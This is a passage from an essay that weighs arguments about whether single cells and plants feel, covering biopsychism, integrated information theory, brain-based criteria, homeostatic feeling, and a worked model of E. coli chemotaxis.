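Reber and colleagues' most interesting argument is what they call the emergentist's dilemma. If birds, for example, were the first sentient animals, then at some point parents that felt nothing had offspring that felt something. Anyone who thinks feeling began during animal evolution has to explain how this happened and what neurons contribute that other cells cannot. Reber and colleagues have not found an explanation that satisfies them. They blame the usual research strategy, which starts from human consciousness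 and works down the evolutionary tree to find where consciousness stops.

They admit that they must also explain how the first cell came to feel when the chemistry before it did not. This moves the difficulty to the origin of life, a transition that everyone at least agrees took place. But Reber thinks that life probably appeared when accumulating prebiotic functions crossed a threshold, and this weakens the argument. If life can begin that way, feeling might have too, much later, in animals that already had most of what it required.

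### Where in the cell feeling might be

Baluška and Reber have suggested which parts of a cell could be responsible for feeling. Their list, which Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021) summarise in *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, includes excitable membranes, whose voltage changes when something disturbs them; the cytoskeleton, a shifting scaffold of filaments and tiny tubes; and certain flexible proteins, particularly those with fivefold symmetry. Baluška and Reber suppose that these structures act as "bioelectronic devices" and so contribute to a cell's subjectivity.

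The later version of the theory is less specific. Reber and colleagues now say that the mechanism almost certainly involves many linked functions of the membrane, the cytoskeleton and the exchange of molecules with the surroundings, which together let the cell detect, evaluate and represent events. This is a reasonable list of what a cell uses to sense and respond, but it would explain feeling only if sensing and responding were enough for feeling, so it cannot be used to show that they are.

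The philosopher Derek Ball makes a related complaint about an earlier statement of the theory. In 2016 Reber attributed a mind to any organism with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to its surroundings and the ability to move. He also claimed to dissolve the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why any physical process feels like anything, or feels the way it does. He thought people found this puzzling because they wrongly imagined consciousness as something added to an organism rather than as an inherent part of organic form.

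Ball (2016), in *No help on the hard problem*, answers that philosophers have been identifying conscious states with brain states since the 1950s, and so have long denied that consciousness is an added element. One can still ask why a given brain state hurts and, in the same way, why a drop in sugar should feel like anything to a bacterium. Ball contrasts this with water. We can see how many H2O molecules together would have the familiar features of water, but nobody can yet see how a flexible boundary, sensitivity and movement would amount to an inner life.

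This objection doesn't support the view that feeling needs neurons, because Ball thinks the same question applies to it. But it does weaken Reber's confident claim about where the boundary lies, because until someone can explain why the features on his list matter, there is little reason to believe that sentience begins exactly where they do. Ball still thinks that studying very simple organisms might be a good way to look for a theory of consciousness, even if the Cellular Basis of Consciousness isn't one.

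### Many sentient cells in one body

Reber and colleagues hold that the cells of a many-celled organism stay semi-autonomous and use their own sentience as the body develops. A human being would then be made of trillions of feeling cells. Yet each person seems to have a single stream of experience, in which the needs of a particular skin cell play no part. Panpsychists face a similar difficulty, called the combination problem. If the smallest things have experiences, it is hard to see how these could add up to the experiences of a larger thing.

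According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, Baluška and Reber answer that cells join together in two ways. Cells communicate on the same principles as synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and neighbouring cells influence each other through electric and electromagnetic fields. Baluška and Reber call cells that interact through such fields an ephaptic unit. Their best candidate in plants is the transition zone of the root, between the dividing cells at the tip and the lengthening cells behind them. Electrical fields are strongest there, the cells' signals oscillate in step, and the root combines sensory information to direct its growth.

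This may well explain how many cells come to act as one, but not how many feeling cells could become one feeling subject. Two people can exchange signals constantly, and even move in step, while each keeps their own experiences. If the right kind of interaction did fuse cells into one subject, Reber and Baluška would have to say which kind, and whether the separate cells go on feeling afterwards.

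The answer also has an odd implication for a plant being eaten by a caterpillar. The cells at the edge of the bite would each feel something, but any experience belonging to the plant as a whole would most likely occur in its many root tips, far from the caterpillar. Someone who accepts the theory could reasonably believe that the caterpillar distresses a few hundred leaf cells, the whole plant, each root tip separately, or all of these, since the theory provides no way to choose between them.

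### Awareness, self-movement and coherence

The biologist Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote that consciousness in its simplest sense is awareness of the outside world, and so attributed it to every cell. The philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone argued that a creature that moves itself also senses itself moving, so a basic bodily consciousness is as old as self-movement. Her argument would cover swimming bacteria but not obviously rooted plants, whereas Margulis and Sagan's covers both. Both arguments have the same weakness as the old inference from irritability, because a cell might respond to the world, or to its own swimming, without feeling anything.

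In *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* (2021), the microbiologist Vic Norris proposes a process that would give bacteria qualia, the felt character of experiences such as seeing blue or having a sore knee. A cell uses only some of its components at any time, and it must select a set that works together. A bacterium that switched on its genes for rapid growth and its genes for surviving hardship at once would lose out to its rivals. Norris compares this selection to picking an amateur football team each week. Last week's players are likely to play again, partly because they have already arranged their transport, but the players also have to suit one another. He calls the contest between continuity with the past and fit with the present "competitive coherence".

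Norris wrote a program that learns sequences of responses in this way, and does not claim that the program feels anything. The model gives a plausible account of how a cell settles on one course of action. Norris also hypothesizes that in living systems each new state comes with a quale, which may help to bring the state about, but the program learned its task without qualia. He extends the hypothesis to ecosystems and the whole planet, where he expects qualia to be strongest, so anyone who accepts it for bacteria would have to consider accepting it for these larger systems too.

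### The separate case for plants

Plants have always been a difficult case for the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. The 2016 wording, which refers to flexible walls and locomotion, seems to exclude them, and Reber opposed plant sentience at the time. By 2018, after criticism from the philosopher Paco Calvo, he was agnostic. He saw a reason to expect sentience in plants, because they descend from cells that he believed were sentient and evolution seldom discards a useful trait. But he also thought that sentience uses a lot of energy. In his view, a swimming cell needs sentience, but a rooted organism might do better to use the energy elsewhere, so the ancestors of plants may have lost it.

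Reber added that his theory would be valid whether or not plants had abandoned sentience. That is hard to reconcile with the later claim that life and sentience always go together, since a plant that had abandoned sentience would be alive but feel nothing. In 2023 Reber and colleagues dropped this possibility and said the theory entails that plants are sentient, citing reports of learning and decision-making in plants and plants' sensitivity to anaesthetics.

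Calvo (2017), in *What Is It Like to Be a Plant?*, asks whether plants could meet the standard that Andrew Barron and Colin Klein used to argue that insects have experiences. This argument does not depend on whether single cells feel. Barron and Klein thought that basic awareness in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, which combines information from the senses and the body into a single model of the animal in its surroundings. Parts of the insect brain do a similar job, so they concluded that insects probably have experiences too.

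They excluded two other animals for different reasons. A box jellyfish steers by its eyes and avoids obstacles, but it has no centre that brings its subsystems together. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a central nervous system and can learn, but when hungry it widens a random search and shows no sign of anticipating where food will be. They dismissed plants in one sentence.

Calvo argues that plants pass on both counts. They have no neurons, but ordinary plants as well as the Venus flytrap fire electrical spikes that help integrate the plant's body. Plants also seem to anticipate events. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo mention a mallow, *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for some days when they can no longer track the sun. Calvo concludes that some plants may have experiences if insects do.

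Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe more parallels between plants and animals. Plants contain many of the chemicals that animals use as neurotransmitters, including glutamate, serotonin and dopamine. Narrow channels between plant cells work much like certain electrical junctions between animal cells, and the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars, also carries electrical signals over long distances. Dodder, a parasitic vine, uses airborne chemicals to find host plants, and prefers tomato to wheat when it can reach both.

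Some of these parallels are weaker evidence than they look. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo themselves say that much of the molecular machinery, including ion channels, is older than nervous systems, so plants and animals would share it whether or not plants had anything like an animal's organisation. Barron and Klein's argument depends on a single model of the creature in its surroundings, and long-distance signals don't show that a plant has one. The mallow's leaves anticipate the sunrise, so they aren't simply reacting to present light, but an internal daily rhythm could turn them without any such model.

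Calvo has a better case when he complains of a double standard. Insects and vertebrates have very different brains, so Barron and Klein had to argue from similar function rather than shared anatomy. They therefore cannot dismiss plants just for lacking the anatomy. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas takes the point further in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021), quoting the biologist Conrad Waddington's remark that the only way to find out whether something is conscious is to ask it. Critics who deny consciousness to plants grant it to many animals that cannot answer either.

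The evidence for feeling is stronger in dogs than in plants. People believe dogs feel pain because dogs resemble them in nerves, behaviour and ancestry, and they know from their own case that those things can go with pain. The resemblance weakens gradually through fish and insects and is much weaker in plants. Applying the same standard to every organism would therefore justify different degrees of confidence that each one feels pain, but not certainty that plants feel nothing.

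Writers who make the case for plants differ in how much they claim. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo want scientists to investigate plant consciousness, but say explicitly that they are not offering a positive argument for it. They accept that calling plants sentient may be premature while nobody agrees on what consciousness requires. They argue that critics beg the question by inferring from the absence of a brain that plants feel nothing. Calvo's conditional conclusion about insects is similarly modest. Reber and colleagues, by contrast, assert that plants are conscious, as does Trewavas.

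Trewavas proposes to keep "consciousness" for human beings, with their language, and to use "awareness" for all other organisms. He counts an organism as aware if it detects changes around it, assesses them and alters its behaviour to improve its chances of survival. Plants plainly do this. He then notes that several authorities treat awareness and consciousness as the same thing, and concludes that plants can be described as conscious. But when one of these authorities, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, uses the words interchangeably, he means awareness that someone experiences. Trewavas has shown that plants evaluate, but his conclusion about consciousness depends on switching between two meanings of "aware".

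### Integrated information in growing tips

Trewavas also has an argument that does not depend on definitions in this way. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed and Koch helped to develop, identifies consciousness with a property that systems without neurons could also have. This property, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's parts constrain one another. It is roughly the information in the whole system minus the information in its parts considered separately, and it is zero if the parts make no difference to one another. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo explain that, on this theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is greater than zero and it is not part of a larger system with a higher Φ.

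Trewavas thinks the relevant systems in plants are the meristems, the regions at the tips of shoots and roots where cells divide and new tissue forms. If a meristem is cut in half lengthwise, neither half works until it regenerates, and the plant then has two growing tips. He says this is what we would expect of a region of integrated information. He suggests that the cells affect one another through their walls, through an electric current that runs through the growing root, and through waves of calcium, which he likens to the signals between parts of the human brain. On this view, a mature plant has many connected but separately conscious tips.

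The cutting experiments show that the halves of a meristem depend on each other. The halves of a heart also depend on each other, but most people would not infer that a heart has experiences because it fails when cut in two. Trewavas gives no value of Φ for any meristem. His opponents also dispute the comparison with the brain, because they think plants send electrical signals forward without the feedback that the comparison needs.

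Integrated information theory is also hard to reconcile with the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, though defenders of plant sentience sometimes cite both. If a root tip has a higher Φ than its cells, then by the rule just given those cells are not conscious, whereas Reber and Baluška hold that every living cell is. Reber and colleagues reject integrated information theory. They argue that it implies a beaker of sand would become conscious when shaking made the grains begin to sort by size. They also mention that 124 scholars signed a 2023 letter calling the theory pseudoscience, although other experts defended it.

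Even a high Φ would not show that a plant feels distress. In integrated information theory, Φ measures how much consciousness a system has, while the character of an experience depends on the pattern of relations among the system's parts. Nobody has identified a pattern in a meristem that would make its experience unpleasant when a caterpillar attacks.

### Emotion without consciousness

In *Plant emotion revisited*, Forsman and Jussila (2026) think that because plants have no brain, they cannot experience feelings in the human sense. But they point out that some human emotional processes take place without awareness, and they propose that plants have an emotional system that always works that way. They call this system *emotus plantarum* and identify it with the signals that coordinate a plant's responses to its surroundings.

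Forsman and Jussila distinguish reflexes from emotions. A reflex ties one stimulus to one response, whereas an emotion gives an animal time to prepare several responses and take in more of the situation. Plants combine many signals, and their current state changes how they respond to new ones, so Forsman and Jussila think plant behaviour is more like emotion than reflex. They reinterpret twelve common claims for plant consciousness, along with the replies from Jon Mallatt and his colleagues. For example, advocates say that plants communicate with awareness, and Mallatt's side says that they merely exchange signals. Forsman and Jussila say that plants communicate emotionally but not consciously.

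The distinction between emotion and feeling is useful, and it keeps us from treating plant behaviour as evidence of distress merely because it is complex. Forsman and Jussila's positive proposal is much less convincing. They say researchers could test it by measuring electrical signals, but no one disputes that plants have such signals, and Forsman and Jussila don't say what measurement would show signalling without emotion. They describe the energy that moves through a plant as emotional and not merely mechanical, but don't explain the physical difference. For the currents involved in human emotion they cite Cleve Backster, whose lie-detector experiments inspired *The Secret Life of Plants*, although they acknowledge that popular books of this kind often rest on anecdotal or pseudoscientific claims.

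If their proposal is right, the plant under attack has an emotion but feels no distress. They therefore agree with Mallatt's side about what the plant undergoes and disagree only about what to call the system that responds.

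## The case that feeling begins with nervous systems

The best evidence that feeling depends on a brain comes from humans. Damage to the brain can reduce or end a person's consciousness, while someone who loses a leg remains as conscious as before. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) use this contrast against the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, the theory that all cells are conscious. If it were true, they argue, losing cells outside the brain should also reduce a person's consciousness.

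Reber replies that these cells handed over some of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved. Mallatt and colleagues doubt that anyone could test this, and Reber himself calls it speculative. But the contrast shows only what human consciousness depends on. A bacterium has no brain to damage, so the contrast doesn't supply the principled reason Reber asks for why experience needs a nervous system. Opponents of biopsychism offer different reasons, and they don't all attribute experience to the same animals.

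### Mapped senses and whole-body learning

Mallatt and colleagues base their answer on work by Mallatt, an evolutionary biologist, and the neuroscientist Todd Feinberg. Feinberg and Mallatt distinguish experiencing an image of the world from feeling good or bad, and look for a separate sign of each.

Feinberg and Mallatt assume that an organism with detailed maps from several senses experiences them as images. In human vision, signals from neighbouring points in a scene travel along neighbouring paths, and a chain of several neurons preserves this arrangement, or map, all the way to the cortex. The brain also maps the surface of the body and the frequencies of sounds. Feinberg and Mallatt reason that maps take energy to build, so an organism that builds them probably uses them to guide its movements.

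The sign of feeling good or bad is a demanding form of operant learning, which means changing behaviour because of its consequences. The organism must learn a new action that uses its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. Mallatt and colleagues count this as double evidence of feeling, because the food first attracts the rat and the memory of it later motivates the rat to act.

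They require so much because simpler operant learning can happen without a brain. In one experiment, researchers cut a rat's spinal cord off from its brain and fixed a rod to the rat's leg. When the leg drooped, the rod dipped into salt water and completed a circuit, and the shock made the leg lift. With repetition, the leg stayed up longer and longer, so the cord had learned to delay the next shock. Most researchers think that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing.

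Mallatt and colleagues find both signs in all vertebrates, all arthropods (including insects, spiders and crabs) and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). The last common ancestor of these three groups had no brain, so they conclude that consciousness evolved three times.

Mallatt and colleagues illustrate the use of mental maps with an experiment on jumping spiders. From the top of a tall cylinder, a spider could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the ground, where the prey was out of sight, and choose between two routes made of bent poles. Clear plastic sealed in the prey's smell, so there was no trail to follow. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, though they had never seen the apparatus. Mallatt and colleagues say that nobody has shown a plant doing anything similar, because experiments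 on plants have always left a stimulus for the plant to follow.

Feinberg and Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, also list what the brains of the three groups have in common:

- many neurons, perhaps more than 100,000, of many different types
- elaborate sense organs, such as eyes
- layers of processing that send signals back and forth, with brain waves synchronising them
- pathways that build maps or mark states as good or bad, and that feed into the regions that prepare movement
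- mechanisms for arousal and selective attention
- memory

Jellyfish, clams, sea stars and worms lack this combination, though most of them have nerves and some have simple brains. On this account, feeling began some time after nervous systems did. A clam is as precarious as a bacterium, so if Feinberg and Mallatt are right, many animals also stay alive without feeling distress.

Taiz, Alkon and colleagues (2019), in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, apply these findings to plants and put the likelihood that plants are conscious at "effectively nil". In UC Santa Cruz's *Plants don't think, they grow*, Lincoln Taiz argued more simply that if even some animals lack consciousness, plants almost certainly lack it too.

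Mallatt and colleagues also look for anything in plants that might function as a brain. Most researchers who study consciousness in animals think it needs extensive two-way signalling between neurons, and nobody has detected such electrical feedback in a plant. The roots and shoots of legumes do exchange signals to control the growth of the nodules that house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, but most of these signals are molecules that travel through the plant's vessels.

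The root's transition zone, which Baluška and his colleagues have compared to a brain, also loses its cells quickly. In maize, growth pushes all of them out about every 4.7 hours, which leaves little time for a stable network to form. Seedlings lack the cross-links between strands of phloem that other writers have compared to a network of neurons, yet they do many of the things that writers cite as signs of consciousness in mature plants. These are strong objections to particular proposals about where a plant's consciousness might be, but they don't exclude the kind of feeling that Reber attributes to single cells, which needs no such network.

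### Can criteria taken from brains exclude a plant?

The obvious objection is that Feinberg and Mallatt took their criteria from animals with brains, so an organism without a brain was bound to fail them. Their partial answer, in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, is that most researchers start from the mammalian cortex, whereas they started from their assumptions about maps and learning. Learning is something an organism does, and Mallatt and colleagues allow that a map could be in a "brain or body". A plant that learned a new behaviour from rewards, or that turned out to contain a detailed map of its surroundings, would therefore count in favour of plant consciousness.

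The objection does apply to the list of brain features. Feinberg and Mallatt compiled it by examining the animals that had already met their criteria, all of which have brains. They describe the features as "collectively sufficient" for consciousness. If so, anything that has them all is conscious, but something that lacks them might be conscious for another reason. To conclude from the list that the likelihood of plant consciousness is "effectively nil", Taiz and colleagues must also claim that nothing else is sufficient for consciousness. Plants don't resemble the animals that clearly feel, which makes this claim likely but not almost certain.

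Maps also matter much less for distress than for seeing. Feinberg and Mallatt say the circuits for affect encode good and bad, not positions in space. They think affect in mammals comes mainly from regions below the cortex, and cite children born with little or no cortex who still show strong emotional behaviour. Other researchers believe all mammalian consciousness comes from the cortex. But if Feinberg and Mallatt are right, a creature could feel bad without an image of anything, and the lack of maps in bacteria and plants would not show that they feel no distress.

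Learning is better as evidence of feeling than as an account of what feeling is. Taiz and colleagues say the simplest conscious brain has inborn emotional reactions, including fear and pain, which learning then links to particular cues. A creature could presumably have these reactions without being able to learn much from them.

The spinal cord experiment shows that learning of this kind is poor evidence of feeling, but it doesn't show that a bacterium feels nothing. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that single cells need not feel, because people and animals do many similar things unconsciously. Thompson replies that many unconscious processes in an animal, such as the fine adjustments that keep a person balanced, depend on the life of a conscious creature. A spinal cord is part of such a creature, but a bacterium is a whole organism.

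Taiz and colleagues also argue that plants have no use for consciousness. Plants live on sunlight and don't chase prey or run from predators. They grow largely by taking up water, which takes less energy than making protein, so they would gain little from what Taiz and colleagues call "energy-expensive mental faculties". Ginsburg and Jablonka, who also doubt that plants feel, think it is as much a mistake to ask how much energy sentience takes as to ask how much energy being alive takes. In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich says that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness takes a lot of energy. Without it, the argument from energy use is weak, whether Taiz uses it against plants or Reber uses it to suggest that plants lost a sentience they once had.

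### Regulating life without feeling it

In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), the neuroscientists Antonio and Hanna Damasio approach the question through homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's internal conditions within the range it needs to survive. All organisms do this, but the Damasios hold that bacteria and plants do it covertly. On their account, these organisms detect what is happening and respond intelligently, but they do not represent the problem they are solving and so do not experience it.

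The Damasios would say, for example, that nothing in a starving bacterium represents the cell as short of food. They add that the intelligence of a bacterium's behaviour belongs more to the species than to the individual. The bacterium need not know why tumbling helps, because natural selection has favoured cells that tumble at the right time.

Animals with nervous systems can also regulate themselves through what the Damasios call homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being. These feelings depend on interoceptive neurons, which carry signals from the organs, blood vessels, glands and immune system to the parts of the nervous system that regulate life.

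Interoceptive neurons differ from most of the neurons that serve sight or hearing. Their fibres have little or no myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals and shields many nerve fibres from their surroundings, so their signals are slow and nearby molecules can affect them. Some of the clusters of neurons that handle interoception also lack the barrier that keeps many substances in the blood out of most of the brain, so molecules in the blood can act on them directly.

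An interoceptive neuron is exposed to the condition of the body it monitors. The Damasios say that neural and bodily processes "co-mingle", and they think this is the main source of feeling.

The nervous system can also change what it monitors, because it lies inside the body. When tissue is injured, the nervous system can produce pain, and it can also release chemicals that counter the damage and dull the pain. It does not interact this way with the outside world, where looking at a tree, for example, does not change the tree.

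The Damasios think the result is a continuous sense of how life is going, which lets the animal notice that something is wrong and that it may need to act. The animal can then choose and deliberate about matters that a bacterium handles automatically. They conclude that consciousness needs both a nervous system and a living body for that system to monitor.

This is the clearest account of how an organism could maintain itself without feeling. On this account, the enactivists are right about the activity of a cell, and the most basic feelings are about the precariousness of the body. But an organism does not feel a need simply because it has the need and responds to it. A bacterium has needs and responds to them, but it lacks a system that represents its condition.

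One difficulty with this account is that feelings may not require the kind of representation the Damasios describe. They say that bacteria and plants cannot experience their situation because they cannot make maps or images of parts of themselves. But malaise need not involve an image of any part of the body. The Damasios could answer that they use "image" broadly enough to include a vague sense that things are going badly. However, the more broadly they use it, the harder it is to exclude the internal state by which a bacterium registers that conditions are getting worse. They also say at one point that organisms without nervous systems have only a "limited possibility" of representing their situation, which is weaker than saying that they have none.

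The mingling of neurons and body can't be the whole explanation either. In a bacterium, the molecules that carry signals share a single compartment with the metabolism they help to regulate, so signaling is at least as mixed with the rest of the cell as an interoceptive nerve is with the body. If mingling alone produced feeling, bacteria would be strong candidates for it. The Damasios therefore need both a system distinct enough from the rest of the body to represent it and a close physical connection between the two. Perhaps that combination does produce feeling, but they don't explain why it would do more than improve regulation.

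The Damasios also say that bacteria and plants do not *know* that they have sensed or responded to anything. Thompson, however, distinguishes having a feeling from recognising it as one's own, and a bacterium might have a feeling without recognising it. The Damasios would probably reply that feeling hungry is itself the first form of such knowledge, but then they cannot use the absence of knowledge as independent evidence that the bacterium feels nothing.

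Their emphasis on how neurons and body fit together avoids a problem with an earlier proposal. According to Thompson, Antonio Damasio and two colleagues suggested in 2014 that sentience is inherent in excitable cells, whose membrane voltage can suddenly reverse. Neurons are excitable, but so are plant cells, paramecia, amoebae and many bacteria. Excitability therefore gives little reason to restrict feeling to animals.

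### Open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use learning differently from Feinberg and Mallatt. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch's review of their book, explains why they chose learning. Judging by behaviour alone makes it too easy to read human feelings into other creatures, and judging by anatomy alone makes it too easy to dismiss any animal without a cortex. Looking for a cognitive ability that depends on consciousness would avoid both mistakes.

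They took their method from Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. According to *Consciousness*, a later statement of their approach, Gánti began with capacities that most biologists would agree are together enough for life, such as having a boundary, a metabolism and a way of storing information. He then looked for a single, testable ability that nothing could have without all of them. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended number of ways.

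Ginsburg and Jablonka's corresponding list for consciousness appears in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*. A conscious creature on this list:

- combines the features of what it perceives while keeping them distinct
- makes information available throughout its brain
- holds information over time
- assigns values flexibly
- attends selectively
- maps its body and the world
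- acts voluntarily towards goals
- distinguishes itself from other things

They think unlimited associative learning requires all of these. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) presents this ability as a marker of the evolutionary transition from non-conscious to conscious life. An earlier paper, *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016), also proposes that this kind of learning drove the evolution of consciousness, which it takes to include pain and hunger.

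A honey bee can illustrate such learning. The bee might learn that a certain colour and scent together mean nectar, although neither does by itself. This compound stimulus can be one that no bee has met before, so bees could not have evolved a response to it. If another cue regularly comes before the colour and scent, the bee can learn to follow that cue too, and so build up a chain of associations. It can link a cue to a reward that arrives only after the cue has gone. If the flowers run dry, it can learn that the colour and scent no longer mean nectar. The learning is unlimited in the sense that the bee could form an open-ended number of such associations.

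From studies of animal learning, Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that most vertebrates, some arthropods (fruit flies and honey bees) and some cephalopods are capable of unlimited associative learning. They have not found it in nematodes, annelid worms or the sea slug *Aplysia*. Their list is close to Feinberg and Mallatt's, though the latter includes all arthropods. The agreement is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because both groups rely on learning and treat similar kinds of brain integration as signs of consciousness.

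As far as anyone knows, bacteria and plants do not learn in this way, but it doesn't follow that they feel nothing. As Thompson explains, Ginsburg and Jablonka claim that only conscious animals are capable of unlimited associative learning, not that all conscious animals are. Similarly, anyone who passes a driving test can see, but many people who can see have never taken one. Together, the capacities on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list are supposed to be enough for consciousness, but nobody has shown that each is necessary. An organism might feel bad when its food ran out even if it lacked most of the other capacities.

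Ginsburg and Jablonka doubt that single cells feel, mainly because they see no reason to equate sensing with feeling. That doubt does not depend on treating unlimited associative learning as a marker of feeling.

The main objection to the marker is that the listed capacities may accompany consciousness without constituting it, a point Thompson takes from Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers. When people report a conscious experience, for example, the information in it is generally available for them to remember, think about and act on. Scientists agree on that, but disagree about whether this availability is what makes the experience conscious. If it only accompanies consciousness in humans, another animal might have one without the other.

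Testing the marker is difficult too. Birch points to evidence that people can learn to fear a stimulus shown too briefly for them to see, so some learning doesn't need conscious perception. Thompson knows of no experiment that demonstrates unlimited associative learning with unseen stimuli. Heather Browning and Walter Veit point out that even if an experiment demonstrated this in humans, it would not refute Ginsburg and Jablonka, because the people tested would have brains capable of consciousness. A better test would use a creature that certainly lacks consciousness, but there is no independent way to identify one.

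### Feeling as a common currency

Another argument starts from what feelings might be for. An animal often has several needs at once and can act on only one of them. A hungry mouse that smells food near a cat can't both approach the food and stay hidden. Hunger and danger are very different, so the mouse needs a way to compare them. According to the common-currency account, which Veit and Birch have defended, felt valence evolved to allow such comparisons. Each option feels better or worse, so the animal can weigh them on a single scale, much as prices let a shopper compare apples with shoes.

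Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness has a similar advantage, among others. They say it attaches affects to stimuli, which ranks the stimuli by importance and makes decisions easier.

If this is why feeling evolved, we should expect it mainly in organisms that must often choose between incompatible actions. A swimming bacterium mostly faces a simple choice of whether to keep going or tumble. A plant has many growing tips and can extend a root while it makes toxins in a leaf, so it seldom has to commit its whole body to one action. On this view, feeling would have given either of them little evolutionary advantage. If feeling comes in degrees, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith believes, we should expect at most a faint trace of it in them.

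But bacteria and plants do face some trade-offs. A plant that uses sugar to make toxins cannot use the same sugar to grow, and Norris's bacterium has to choose between genes for rapid growth and genes for surviving hardship. A bacterium may also find sugar and a toxin in the same direction. Defenders of the account can reply that these are a few recurring problems, so natural selection can settle in advance how much toxin a given amount of sugar is worth and build the answer into the cell's chemistry. A mouse meets too many new combinations for that, so it needs a more flexible scale.

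This is a plausible reason to expect a common scale of value in animals with many options, but it is harder to show that the scale must be felt. A thermostat that controls both heating and ventilation can compare the two on a single scale, and presumably feels nothing. If an unfelt scale would have guided the mouse just as well, natural selection would not have favoured a felt one.

Mikhalevich raises this problem for all accounts on which valence gave animals an evolutionary advantage. She argues that such accounts make consciousness an adaptation only if valence and consciousness are parts of the same trait. Otherwise, consciousness is a by-product of selection for valence. Defining valence as felt does not help, because we can still ask why the felt kind evolved when an unfelt ranking might have done the same job.

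Consciousness could still have evolved as a by-product. Mikhalevich notes that by-product explanations can be good, but they have to include the mechanism that ties the by-product to what natural selection favoured. If feeling is a by-product, whether bacteria feel depends on whether they have that mechanism. The number of choices they face matters only if it affects the mechanism.

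## Whether a bacterium's behaviour shows concern or feeling

If feeling is a by-product of some biological mechanism, it helps to look closely at the mechanisms a bacterium has. One of them steers the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* towards food and away from some harmful chemicals, and biologists understand it almost molecule by molecule. They call this movement chemotaxis. Thompson uses it to illustrate sense-making, and Reber and his colleagues use it as evidence that bacteria are conscious, so it is a good test of both ideas.

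### Runs, tumbles and a memory of seconds

*E. coli* swims by spinning several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run lasting about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new, random direction. The cell has so little momentum that it would stop within the width of an atom if its motors stopped, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*. Collisions with water molecules also knock it off course. Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010) estimate in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* that these collisions alone would turn it from its original heading in about ten seconds.

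The cell is also too short to detect a difference in concentration between its two ends, as Tjalma and ten Wolde (2024) explain in *Predicting concentration changes via discrete sampling*. Instead, it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, in the following way:

1. Receptors span the cell's membrane. Their outer ends bind particular chemicals, such as the amino acids serine and aspartate, and their inner ends hold an enzyme called CheA.
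2. When a receptor is in its active state, CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and passes it to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate group drifts to the motors and binds there, which makes clockwise rotation, and so a tumble, more likely.
4. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.
5. When an attractant binds to a receptor, the receptor tends to become inactive and CheA stops working. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the run goes on for longer.

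All of this takes a fraction of a second. A slower process supplies the memory. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, and CheB removes them from active ones. Methyl groups push a receptor towards its active state, so they offset the effect of the attractant. They take seconds to build up, so their number reflects the recent past, while the binding of the attractant reflects the present. The receptor's activity depends on the difference between the two.

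### One rise in attractant, with numbers

After a rise in attractant, the cell's tumbling rate returns to its earlier level. Microbiologists call this adaptation. This differs from the enactivists' adaptivity, which concerns the limits within which an organism can stay alive.

Let *a* be the fraction of receptor clusters that are active and *m* the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. Then:

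change in *m* per second = k_R(1 − *a*) − k_B*a*

Here k_R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, and k_B is the rate at which CheB removes them from active ones. Methylation stops changing only when the two terms are equal, which happens when *a* = k_R/(k_R + k_B). This expression does not include the concentration of attractant, so *a* settles at the same value however much attractant surrounds the cell.

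How far the activity moves at first depends on the concentration *c*:

*a* = 1/(1 + e^F), where F = 12 × [ln(1 + *c*/18) − ln(1 + *c*/2900) − 2(*m* − m₀)]

These numbers come from Tjalma and ten Wolde's values for methylaspartate, a close chemical relative of aspartate. Concentrations are in micromoles per litre. The attractant binds half of the inactive receptors at 18 and half of the active ones at 2,900. Twelve receptors switch together, and m₀ is a constant that fixes the starting point. Setting k_R to 0.006 and k_B to 0.014 per second reproduces their resting activity of 0.3 and the measured adaptation time of about ten seconds.

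Suppose that a cell has settled at a concentration of 100, and the concentration suddenly rises to 110. The equations give the following:

| Time | Concentration | Active fraction | Extra methyl groups per receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Just after the rise | 110 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 10 seconds later | 110 | 0.22 | 0.023 |
| 20 seconds later | 110 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 1 minute later | 110 | 0.30 | 0.039 |

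A 10% rise in attractant halves the signalling activity that makes the cell tumble, so the cell runs for longer. Within a minute it is tumbling as often as before. The cell's only record of the rise is about one extra methyl group for every 26 receptors.

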